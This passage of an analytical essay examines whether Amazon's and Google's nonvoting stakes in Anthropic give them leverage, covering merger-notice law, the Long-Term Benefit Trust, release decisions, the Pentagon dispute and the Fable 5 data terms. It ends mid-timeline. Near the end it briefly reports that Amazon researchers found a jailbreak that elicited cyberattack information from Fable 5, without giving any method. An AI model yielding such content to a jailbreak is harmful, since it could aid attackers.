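Mehta issued his decision on remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors and barred it from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app. He wrote that AI had changed the case because the companies developing it were in a better position to compete with Google than any traditional search engine had been for years. His remedy let Google keep its shares in Anthropic, and Google bought many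 more in 2026.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. Neither appeal is likely to lead to a forced sale of Google's Anthropic stake. Appeal courts normally consider only what the parties asked the trial judge to do, and the department was no longer asking for a sale by the time of the hearing on remedies.

### When US law requires notice

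The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions and then wait, usually for 30 days. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic were far above this, but size alone does not trigger the duty to notify. A share purchase is covered only if the shares are "voting securities", which let their owner vote for directors now or after conversion.

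Class N shares fall outside this definition because, under Anthropic's prospectus, they generally gain voting rights only after they are sold to an outside party. Amazon's notes convert into Class N shares.

| Event | Is notice normally required? |
|---|---|
| Amazon or Google buys Class N shares from Anthropic | No |
| Amazon converts its notes into Class N shares | No |
| Amazon exchanges Class N shares or notes for voting shares and keeps them | Yes, before the exchange |
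| Amazon or Google buys over $133.9 million of Class A shares | Yes, unless it is a passive investor |
| Amazon sells a large block to an outside buyer | Yes, by the buyer |

Under these rules, Amazon would not have had to report buying any of its 1.94 billion nonvoting shares, but it would normally have to notify the agencies before buying about 1.5 million Class A shares on Nasdaq, or roughly 0.01% of Anthropic. The exemption for passive investors would be hard for Amazon to use. It requires that the buyer not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions, and the agencies have long regarded competing with the company as inconsistent with that requirement.

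If Anthropic let Amazon convert its notes into Class A shares, the conversion would count as an acquisition. Amazon would have to notify the agencies, even though it had paid for the notes years earlier, and they could then examine the whole relationship before Amazon received any voting rights.

The 2026 investments therefore probably required no notice. The law keeps notifications confidential, so the agencies do not publish whether Amazon or Google filed one anyway. Neither agency has announced a merger case over the investments.

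Before the AI partnerships began, large technology companies were already making many deals without notifying regulators. FTC staff cited an earlier study that found 616 acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft did not have to report. Most were small, but 94 exceeded the size threshold and did not have to be reported for other reasons. Khan responded in 2021 by asking the commission to look for loopholes that let deals "fly under the radar".

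The agencies can challenge a deal even if the companies did not have to report it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying any stock, voting or nonvoting, if doing so may substantially reduce competition. It exempts stock bought solely for investment, unless the owner uses it to reduce competition.

American law has no equivalent of the CMA's four-month limit. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought almost 40 years earlier. Du Pont sold paint and fabrics to General Motors, and the court concluded that its stake, as well as the quality of its products, had helped it win the orders. Other suppliers had lost the chance to compete for them.

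Like du Pont, Amazon and Google own shares in a company they supply, and Amazon would own 23.6% if all its notes converted. But unlike du Pont's shares, theirs carry no votes. It would also be hard to argue that the stakes have shut other suppliers out of Anthropic's business, because Anthropic has made large commitments to Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Broadcom.

Challenging an old deal is difficult even when the buyer has complete control. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp years earlier. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025. In a case about Anthropic, the government would also have to prove that an investor without votes had affected competition.

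### Questions from Congress

In April 2025 two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, wrote to Google about its partnership with Anthropic and to Microsoft about its partnership with OpenAI. They feared that such deals could reduce competition and asked for details. The senators could not legally compel the companies to answer, because only a committee has that power.

Warren's later criticism covered more than competition. Two days after Anthropic published its prospectus, Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (2026) reported her warning that the listing could create financial and AI safety risks.

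Experts interviewed in the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) shared the financial concern and discussed how an AI downturn could hurt people who own no AI shares, for example through their jobs or retirement savings. Competition law would do little about this, because a network of investments can spread losses through the economy even if every company in it competes fiercely.

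### Inquiries in Europe

Competition authorities in Europe began looking at AI partnerships at about the same time as the FTC. In January 2024 the European Commission said it was examining agreements between large digital companies and AI developers. It was also checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. Later that year it concluded that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI.

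That conclusion suggests that the commission would have even less power over the Anthropic stakes, because Microsoft had much closer ties to OpenAI than Amazon or Google has to Anthropic. The commission can normally review an investment as a merger only if the investor gains "decisive influence", which is more than the material influence required in Britain. It could still challenge a particular contract term under the EU's rules on anticompetitive agreements.

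France's competition authority opened a broader inquiry into generative AI in February 2024, and FTC staff noted that it covered Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In an opinion published that June, the authority accepted that such investments could give young companies money and technology they needed, but warned that the investments could also weaken competition or tie those companies to their investors. The opinion was a study of the industry and did not approve or prohibit any deal.

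Germany's rules are better suited to reviewing large non-voting stakes. They apply when an investor acquires 25% of a company's capital, even if it holds a smaller share of the votes. Google's ownership cap keeps it well below that level, and Amazon would be just below it after converting all its notes. German law also covers smaller stakes that give an investor "competitively significant influence", but the authority would have to show where that influence came from.

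### Khan's criticism and the best answer to it

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Khan renewed her criticism of the conflicts of interest the stakes create, as Lichtenberg reported. When the FTC published its study in January 2025, she had said that the partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of key resources and reveal sensitive information.

Anthropic has several suppliers and access to the stock market, which are good reasons not to fear lock-in. Leaving Amazon would still be expensive because chips are scarce and software would have to be rewritten, but that would be true even if Amazon owned no shares in Anthropic.

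The concern about start-ups is harder to assess. Amazon's stake in Anthropic has not stopped it from supplying OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor. A small developer, however, cannot promise to spend $100 billion and may have to wait while Amazon serves the companies that can. But a cloud company has a reason to put its largest customers first whether or not it owns a stake in them.

Khan's point about sensitive information is the most persuasive, given what FTC staff found about direct sales data and the use of a partner's output for training. No misuse of Anthropic's information has become public, but outsiders would be unlikely to learn of any.

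Defenders of the stakes can reply that the information comes mainly from the commercial contracts. If Google sold all its shares, it would still see what its cloud customers spend on Claude and how much computing Anthropic orders. It would also lose a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Strict limits on which Amazon and Google employees may see Anthropic's data would therefore address Khan's strongest concern more directly than forcing either company to sell.

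## Whether the stakes give leverage over the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Amazon and Google cannot vote for any of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of them, a majority. If either company had leverage over the trustees, or over the directors the trustees choose, its lack of votes would matter much less.

### How the Trust works

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against a public purpose, but shareholders normally elect those directors, and most shareholders want profit. Anthropic created the Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of the board. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

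The Trust has five seats. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, as Anthropic noted when Bernanke joined in July 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar vacated the fifth seat in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

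Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. A trustee without the others' support can therefore lose their seat within a year. With four trustees in office, three votes are enough to fill a seat.

The Trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove four directors. The share has no claim on profits, no vote on general matters and no expiry date. In April 2026, the trustees used it to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, hold two of the other seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the fourth seat as still vacant in early October.

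Zinner reports that one of the four board seats the Trust fills needs an additional approval. The Trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats by itself, one short of a majority. No published account describes a role for Amazon or Google in that approval.

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust can block major decisions, but it probably does so through its directors. Those directors owe their legal duties to Anthropic, not the Trust. The trustees cannot tell a director how to vote, though they can replace one they disagree with.

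### The founders' and employees' shares

The general shareholder vote fills the three board seats that the Trust does not. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders choose all three directors as long as most founders agree.

Anthropic also created Class E shares for its employees, excluding the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Employees who join a competitor lose their shares, according to Rijo.

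The employees' votes matter most for changing the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The founders' 50.1% is not enough on its own, so Class E gives employees a check on the founders as well as the trustees.

### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment. In case it worked badly, the original design included a "failsafe" that let a very large majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

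In 2024 the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the Trust's purpose could be defeated if shareholders could overrule, change or abolish it, because the trustees might then be able to do only what shareholders would accept. Anthropic had not published the details of the failsafe that would let shareholders do this, so outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to use.

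Amazon and Google could not have used the failsafe, even when it was at its broadest, because their stock did not count in either of the charter's two supermajority tests. One of those tests also required 85% of the general vote, which would be very hard to get against the founders' wishes.

By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the failsafe. Loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Any way to overrule the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus later that month.

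| | Original design | Shortly before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors the Trust elects | A number that grows to a majority | Four of seven | Four of seven |
| Who elects the others | Shareholders with votes | Ordinary shareholders elect two, voting preferred shareholders one | The general vote, which the founders control |
| Who can overrule the trustees | A very large majority of voting shareholders | Nobody, under the charter alone | Founders and employees together |
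| Role of Amazon and Google | None | None known | None known |

Outside investors lost some power at the listing. Holders of voting preferred stock had elected one director, and the founders now control that seat and two others. Amazon and Google lost no power because their preferred stock had never carried a vote.

The critics also said that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. This point is harder to answer. The trustees have since appointed several directors, but none of the appointments is known to have caused a dispute with shareholders, so the Trust's power in a serious conflict is still untested.

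### Whether Amazon or Google could vote against the Trust

Amazon or Google could control the Trust only by voting, choosing trustees, changing the Trust's rules, or making the directors it elects fear the consequences of a decision. Voting is the weakest of these routes because the Trust alone elects four of the directors, and Class N shares do not count in the general vote for the other three.

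If Amazon and Google sold their shares to an outsider, the shares would become voting stock. But the two stakes together were worth about $308 billion at the listing price, and a buyer of both would have only about 15% of the general vote.

The buyer would have much more power if the founders disagreed and left the decision to the Class A shares, because it would own about 30% of them. Even then, it could win no more than three of the seven seats. Once the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These staggered terms, which companies have long used to slow hostile takeovers, might also make the buyer wait.

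Acquiring the Class T share would be far more effective than buying Class A shares because it would give the buyer control of four board seats. No published rule lets Amazon or Google take it. Anthropic has nevertheless planned for the share being acquired by someone with no commitment to its mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

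The class vote that Delaware law gives Amazon and Google over changes to their own shares is slightly more useful. If Anthropic needed their consent to such a change, they could ask for something in return, such as the appointment of a particular director. But Anthropic decides when to propose a change to Class N, so it could usually avoid giving them that chance. The trustees would also still have to agree to the appointment.

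### Whether they could choose the trustees

Neither company has a disclosed right to nominate or reject a trustee. Anthropic's public descriptions of the trustees' independence mainly concern their interests in Anthropic itself, but a trustee who owns no Anthropic stock could still have ties to Amazon or Google. Shah and Fontaine run non-profit organisations that depend partly on donations, and large technology companies donate to many such organisations. No published evidence suggests that Amazon or Google has tried to influence a trustee through such ties.

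It would also be an unreliable way to gain power. The company would need to win over three trustees, the trustees would have to find suitable directors, and those directors would have to side with the company on the board. Any of these people might refuse, and the company could not openly ask for what it wanted.

Anthropic's managers are much closer to the trustees than Amazon or Google are. When Cuéllar joined the Trust, Anthropic said that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. The board committee that now receives notice of appointments includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over its board makes it a "controlled company". The prospect of an executive job like Cuéllar's could also make a future trustee less willing to oppose management.

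### Whether they could change the rules

Amazon and Google have no known part in the process that lets founders and employees overrule the Trust. They also could not gain Class E votes by hiring Anthropic's staff, because employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, and the votes attached to those shares disappear.

Delaware's class-vote rule protects the Trust too. A charter amendment that removed the Class T share's power to elect directors would normally need the Trust's approval, unless Anthropic's documents already provided another route. The founders could not easily use a merger to avoid this vote, because the board, which has a majority of Trust directors, would have to approve the merger first.

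A lawsuit is a more promising source of leverage. As the lawyers described the trust agreement in 2023, it allowed groups of shareholders to enforce the Trust if they had owned enough of Anthropic's equity for long enough. The description refers to equity, not votes, so non-voting shares might count. If that provision survived the listing, Amazon and Google could be among the few shareholders large enough to use it.

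A right to enforce the Trust would not amount to control over it. A court would ask whether the trustees had departed from their purpose, which, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Trust is also supposed to help balance that purpose with profit, so Amazon could argue that the trustees had ignored Anthropic's need to make money. But its case would be weak if they had considered profit and given it less weight than Amazon wanted.

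The founders and employees would be easier to persuade than a court, partly because they also own Anthropic shares. Each co-founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so a decision by the Trust's directors that cut the share price by 30% would cost each founder about $6 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though. Amazon and Google would have allies with votes in such a dispute, but the founders would have the same financial motive even if Amazon and Google owned no shares.

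### Whether the directors would fear the cost

The best argument that Amazon and Google have leverage is that Anthropic runs Claude largely on their computers and makes many of its sales through their clouds. This leverage would not depend on their shares. Before making a decision that would anger either company, a sensible director would ask how quickly Anthropic could replace it as a supplier. Amazon in particular would be hard to replace quickly.

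This pressure affects directors regardless of who elected them. No one has to make a threat, because directors can foresee the consequences. The Trust's rules keep trustees from having a personal financial interest in Anthropic, but they can't stop directors from caring whether the company has enough chips.

A complete break would also be expensive for Amazon and Google, so a director might worry more about smaller forms of retaliation, such as offering a scarce new batch of chips to another customer first.

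Delaware law gives the directors a lot of freedom to resist pressure from Amazon and Google. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision has met the duty to balance profit against the public purpose, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The directors could therefore accept large costs for the sake of safety. They could also decide that keeping a supplier happy served the mission better, since Anthropic needs chips to pursue it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the prospectus as leaving "wiggle room" in Anthropic's promise.

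Shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Amazon and Google qualify easily, but so do many other investors. The public cannot sue over this, even though it is supposed to benefit from the company's purpose.

### If the Trust's directors wanted to halt training for a year

The balancing duty would be hardest to apply to a very expensive precaution. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, asks the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita what would make a safety commitment last in such a case. Suppose the four directors elected by the Trust want Anthropic to stop training new frontier models for a year but keep selling existing versions of Claude. The other three directors oppose this.

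The four have enough votes, but Anthropic's managers would probably resist. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also reports that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if that fails.

Amazon and Google would lose little as suppliers during the year, because Anthropic would still owe them its minimum payments. They would lose much more as shareholders. If Anthropic's share price fell by 30%, Amazon's shares and notes would lose about $87 billion of their value at the listing price, and Google's shares about $44 billion.

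Google might also gain from the halt, since some customers who wanted the newest models would move from Claude to Gemini. If that added more than $44 billion to Google's value, Google would be better off overall. Amazon's Nova models are less likely to attract those customers, so Amazon would have a stronger reason to oppose the plan.

| What the investor could lawfully do | What it would cost the investor | Effect on the plan |
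|---|---|---|
| Object, in private or in public | Little money, though private talks could limit its freedom to trade | Depends on persuading a director |
| Sue the directors | Legal fees and a public dispute with a major customer | Unlikely to succeed if they considered the decision properly |
| Withhold promised money if Anthropic misses revenue targets (Google only) | The chance to invest up to $10 billion more | Small, because Anthropic has so much cash |
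| Sell shares | A lower price for the shares it still owned | No direct effect, because the buyers could not remove the Trust's directors |
| Offer new chips to other customers first | Future business from Anthropic | Weak during the halt, stronger near its end |
| Offer jobs to Anthropic's researchers | Salaries, and a fall in the value of its own stake | Could make the board give way |

Amazon could not hold back its remaining $15 billion in the same way, because that money does not depend on Anthropic's sales. Neither company could lawfully switch off computers that Anthropic had already paid for, unless the contract allowed it for some other reason.

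The threat to withhold new chips, normally the suppliers' most obvious one, would be unusually weak during a halt, because Anthropic would have spare computers after it stopped training and could use many of them to serve customers. The threat would become more serious toward the end of the year, when Anthropic would need much more capacity to catch up and might find that other companies had already reserved it.

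Job offers would probably be the most effective response. Microsoft's offer to hire Sam Altman and his staff added to the pressure on OpenAI's board in 2023, although Microsoft had no seat on it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left after his return. Amazon or Google could make a similar offer to Anthropic researchers who wanted to keep training models.

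Carrying out such an offer would be expensive for either company. Each 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $29 billion and Google about $15 billion, and losing its best researchers could easily cause a larger fall. But if the offer were credible, the directors might give way before anyone left.

The OpenAI episode might not repeat itself, for two reasons. First, many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about dangerous AI, so they might support a halt, whereas most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back. Second, nobody above OpenAI's directors could replace them with people who shared their view. If Anthropic's four directors resigned under pressure, the trustees could appoint others who also favoured the halt, though one of the seats would need the additional approval.

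Several people inside Anthropic could stop the plan more directly than Amazon or Google:

- One of the four directors could change sides, which would turn a 4–3 majority into a 3–4 defeat.
- The chief executive could defeat the plan if one of the four seats was empty and the vote was tied. Loops reports that the charter in force before the listing gave him the deciding vote.
- Three trustees could remove a director who supported the halt.
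- The founders and employees could overrule the Trust together, though organising this would take time.

Anthropic's managers could also threaten to resign. But if enough founders left, the Class F share, which gives the founders control of the general vote, would disappear. The Trust would then be the most powerful body in the company, the opposite of what founders resigning in protest would want.

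### Protection from shareholders and dependence on suppliers

Strong evidence indicates that the Trust is insulated from Amazon and Google in deciding who sits on the board. They have no vote, no trustee and no known way to change the rules, and this was already true before the listing. KSL's report describes the whole structure as insulating Anthropic from investor pressure, which is accurate for these two investors.

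The view that founders and employees are the stronger check on the Trust is also convincing, because they can overrule it, while Amazon and Google can only try to persuade them to. An investor that wanted to stop the Trust's directors would do better to lobby the seven founders than the four trustees. But the founders have at least as much reason as the trustees to keep Anthropic independent of its suppliers.

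Neither view covers commercial dependence, which affects the board regardless of voting rights. In a halt, dependence would affect when and how the directors acted more than whether they could act. The directors would find it much harder to ignore Amazon if a decision required more chips rather than fewer.

The balance will change as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone, and he sees it as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. With no Class F share, whoever had bought Amazon's or Google's Anthropic stock could compete for three board seats on equal terms with other public shareholders. The Trust's four directors would still have a majority, but without a united group of founders alongside them, they would have to deal with Anthropic's suppliers and public shareholders largely on their own.

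## Whether the stakes give leverage over model releases

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns decisions about when to release a model to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The directors do not normally make these decisions, so an investor that wanted a model sooner would have to influence those two people, regardless of who elected the board.

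### Who decides on a release

A release decision covers whether Anthropic offers a model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Anthropic can, for example, sell a model only to a few approved companies, or release it to everyone but block requests for help with cyberattacks. It can also forbid certain uses in its contracts.

The policy is voluntary and deals with catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Amodei and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

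The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create. This is a useful check because commercial pressure is most likely to affect safety decisions through fear of falling behind competitors.

The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. If Amazon or Google asked for a contractual right to insist on a release, the officer should notice before Anthropic signs. But the policy leaves Anthropic a great deal of discretion.

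Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company less discretion before February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic alone has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic attributes the change to its competitors and does not mention its investors. It argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

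The change could still help an investor. Under the old rule, Amodei could have told Amazon he had to wait. Now he would usually have to defend a delay as his own judgment.

### Leverage and shared interest

Leverage is the ability to make someone worse off for making a decision you dislike. Amazon has leverage over a release if it can make a delay more harmful to Anthropic, even if it never does so. It uses that leverage when it threatens to do this or does it.

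Anthropic and its investors share an interest in revenue. Anthropic might rush out a model to win customers even if Amazon and Google owned none of its shares, so a hurried release that pleased Amazon would not show that Amazon had caused it.

Suppose delaying a model release is worth *V* to Anthropic, in safety and reputation, and would cost it *L* in lost sales. Without investor pressure, Anthropic delays if *V* is greater than *L*. If an investor can add a further cost, *C*, Anthropic delays only if *V* is greater than *L* + *C*, so the investor changes the outcome only when *V* is between *L* and *L* + *C*. If *V* is $2 billion and *L* is $0.8 billion, *C* would have to be more than $1.2 billion to prevent the delay. Leverage matters most when the decision is close, which is also when outsiders would find it hardest to detect.

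### The argument that investors can hurry Anthropic

The argument that the stakes give leverage over model releases has four premises: delaying a release costs Anthropic revenue, the lost revenue hurts its funding and its sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, the two companies can add to that cost, and Anthropic would give in.

There is good evidence that caution can cost revenue. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' objections to the data terms of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. He also blames stronger competition from OpenAI and the poor reception of several other Claude models.

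A short delay might not cost much, though. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's sales are about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $780 million in sales, or 0.3% of the nearly $250 billion Anthropic had after its listing. A longer delay could cost far more if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

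*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The rise is evidence against the idea that shareholders always punish caution, but one day's trading does not prove that delays benefit them. Buyers may have concluded that the next model was very powerful, or hoped that the laws Amodei proposed the same day would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

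Anthropic's funding has depended only weakly on revenue since the listing, because the company can do without the $10 billion that Google could still withhold.

The cloud providers would also lose little from a delay. About 40% of the $780 million, or $310 million, would have come through cloud marketplaces. At a fee of 16 to 35 cents per dollar, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would together lose $50 million to $110 million in fees. A fall of a tenth of one percent in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon more than that combined loss. Amazon and Google therefore have more reason to care about a delay as shareholders than as resellers.

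Amazon and Google could put pressure on Anthropic over a delayed release, but almost entirely as suppliers and resellers. For example, they could give another customer priority for scarce chips or promote other models. Amazon might also argue that a long delay broke Anthropic's promise to offer future models on Bedrock, although no deadline for that promise is public. Its shares alone would let Amazon do little except complain or sell them.

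The final premise, that Anthropic would give way, is the hardest to test. Against it, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an incentive to say this, but the November pause supports him. The pause also went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. However, the pause does not show how Amodei would respond to a serious threat from Amazon, because there is no public sign that Amazon made one.

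### Telling a shareholder's influence from a supplier's

When Anthropic does something that suits Amazon, the cause could be Amazon's shares, its contracts or neither. One way to separate these is to ask whether Anthropic would have done the same if Amazon had sold all its shares but still supplied computing and resold Claude, and then whether it would have done so if Amazon had kept the shares but had no commercial relationship with Anthropic.

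Other companies provide a rough check on these thought experiments. For instance, the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq own Anthropic shares but are not cloud companies.

### The dispute with the Department of War

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026, a day before the department's deadline, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Fortune (2026).

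Fortune reported that the contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The department's threat to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" was a much larger danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed the label would force every government contractor to stop using Claude in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority over what contractors did outside their defence work. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) took its figure from the total Anthropic had raised from more than 200 investors.

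Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people briefed on the meeting (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). This might not have been a snub, since one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make matters worse.

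Jassy also talked to Amodei about the dispute, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), but what he said is not public. An industry group that includes Amazon expressed concern about the proposed label in a letter that did not name Anthropic.

More is known about what other investors wanted. Reuters reported that Lightspeed and Iconiq were discussing possible solutions with Anthropic's executives, and that some investors were approaching their contacts in the administration. Investors told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some were frustrated with Amodei, and one person described the dispute as "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others recognised that appearing to give in would alienate employees and customers who admired his position. The investors' main aim was to avoid a ban on Claude across all Pentagon contractors. Reuters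 did not report that Amazon or Google had asked Amodei to drop the two exceptions.

Anthropic kept the exceptions and received the formal designation in early March. According to Fortune, Amodei said its scope was narrower than the threats had suggested. Anthropic challenged it in court. Whatever Amazon and Google thought of the dispute, they did not withhold money or stop selling Claude. On 7 April both announced that selected customers could use Anthropic's newest model, and later that month they promised Anthropic up to $65 billion between them.

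Amazon would probably have behaved much the same if it had owned no shares. It sells cloud services to the government, and Anthropic had supplied its models for classified work through Amazon, so Jassy had business reasons to avoid a quarrel with Hegseth. If Amazon had owned shares but had no military contracts to protect, it might have pushed for a settlement, as Lightspeed and Iconiq did. That probably would not have changed the result, since their efforts did not change Anthropic's position.

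If the government had enforced Hegseth's broad reading of the label, Amazon and Google would have had to choose between Claude and their own Pentagon contracts. Anthropic would have faced that risk even if they had owned none of its shares, because they were its suppliers and resellers.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The model the cloud providers offered on 7 April, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in critical software. Anthropic considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for a general release. Instead, the company created Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

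*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft among the 12 launch partners. About 40 more American software companies joined later. Anthropic announced that participants could reach the model directly or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, at $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised $100 million of free use.

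Amazon and Google could sell Mythos Preview to only a few customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presented it as part of Glasswing, and Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice president, described a private preview for a "select group" of customers. As resellers, both companies would have earned more from a general release. They did not get one, but there is no public report that either company asked for it.

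Amazon and Google may have been content to wait for a wider release. Amazon gained time to repair its own software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted such a large model. Both points are inferences, but they make the restricted release a weak test of whether Anthropic would give up revenue against its investors' wishes.

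Amazon's early access did not depend on its shares in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan describe the launch partners as technology and financial companies whose systems controlled critical infrastructure, and AWS would fit that description no matter who owned Anthropic. An investor that ran no such systems would have had a much weaker claim to early access.

The US government influenced who could use the model more visibly than any investor did. Officials later approved a list of 111 further organisations that Anthropic gave them. When the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, it quickly did so, according to a source close to the company.

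### The data terms of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the Mythos model with added safeguards for general use. One safeguard required customers using Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. For all earlier models, this data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

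Anthropic wanted the data to help it detect new kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, which get around a model's restrictions. Securosis, a security research firm, stressed that the requirement came from Anthropic, not AWS. It argued that Amazon had given up Bedrock's main attraction, its position as a neutral broker between customers and AI developers.

In this case Anthropic had the stronger bargaining position. Amazon wanted to sell Fable 5 and accepted a condition that weakened its own product. Microsoft reportedly restricted access to the model because of the retention policy (Windows Report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*), but Anthropic kept the policy. Anthropic's list of covered models shows the same 30-day minimum on every platform for Fable 5.1, released on 31 August.

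Besides safety, the terms may have benefited Anthropic by showing it how customers use Claude on Bedrock, which it normally knows little about. But Anthropic lost some sales because of the terms, according to Mowshowitz. It kept them even in the months before its listing, when it had the most reason to want fast growth.

Amazon's shares probably made no difference to the terms. A reseller with no stake would also have complained that the terms made its service less attractive, and would have had the same reason to accept them. A shareholder that did not resell Claude could have complained only about lost revenue.

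### How a warning from Amazon led to the withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government intervened. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that they said gave users information they could use in a cyberattack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the jailbreak |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
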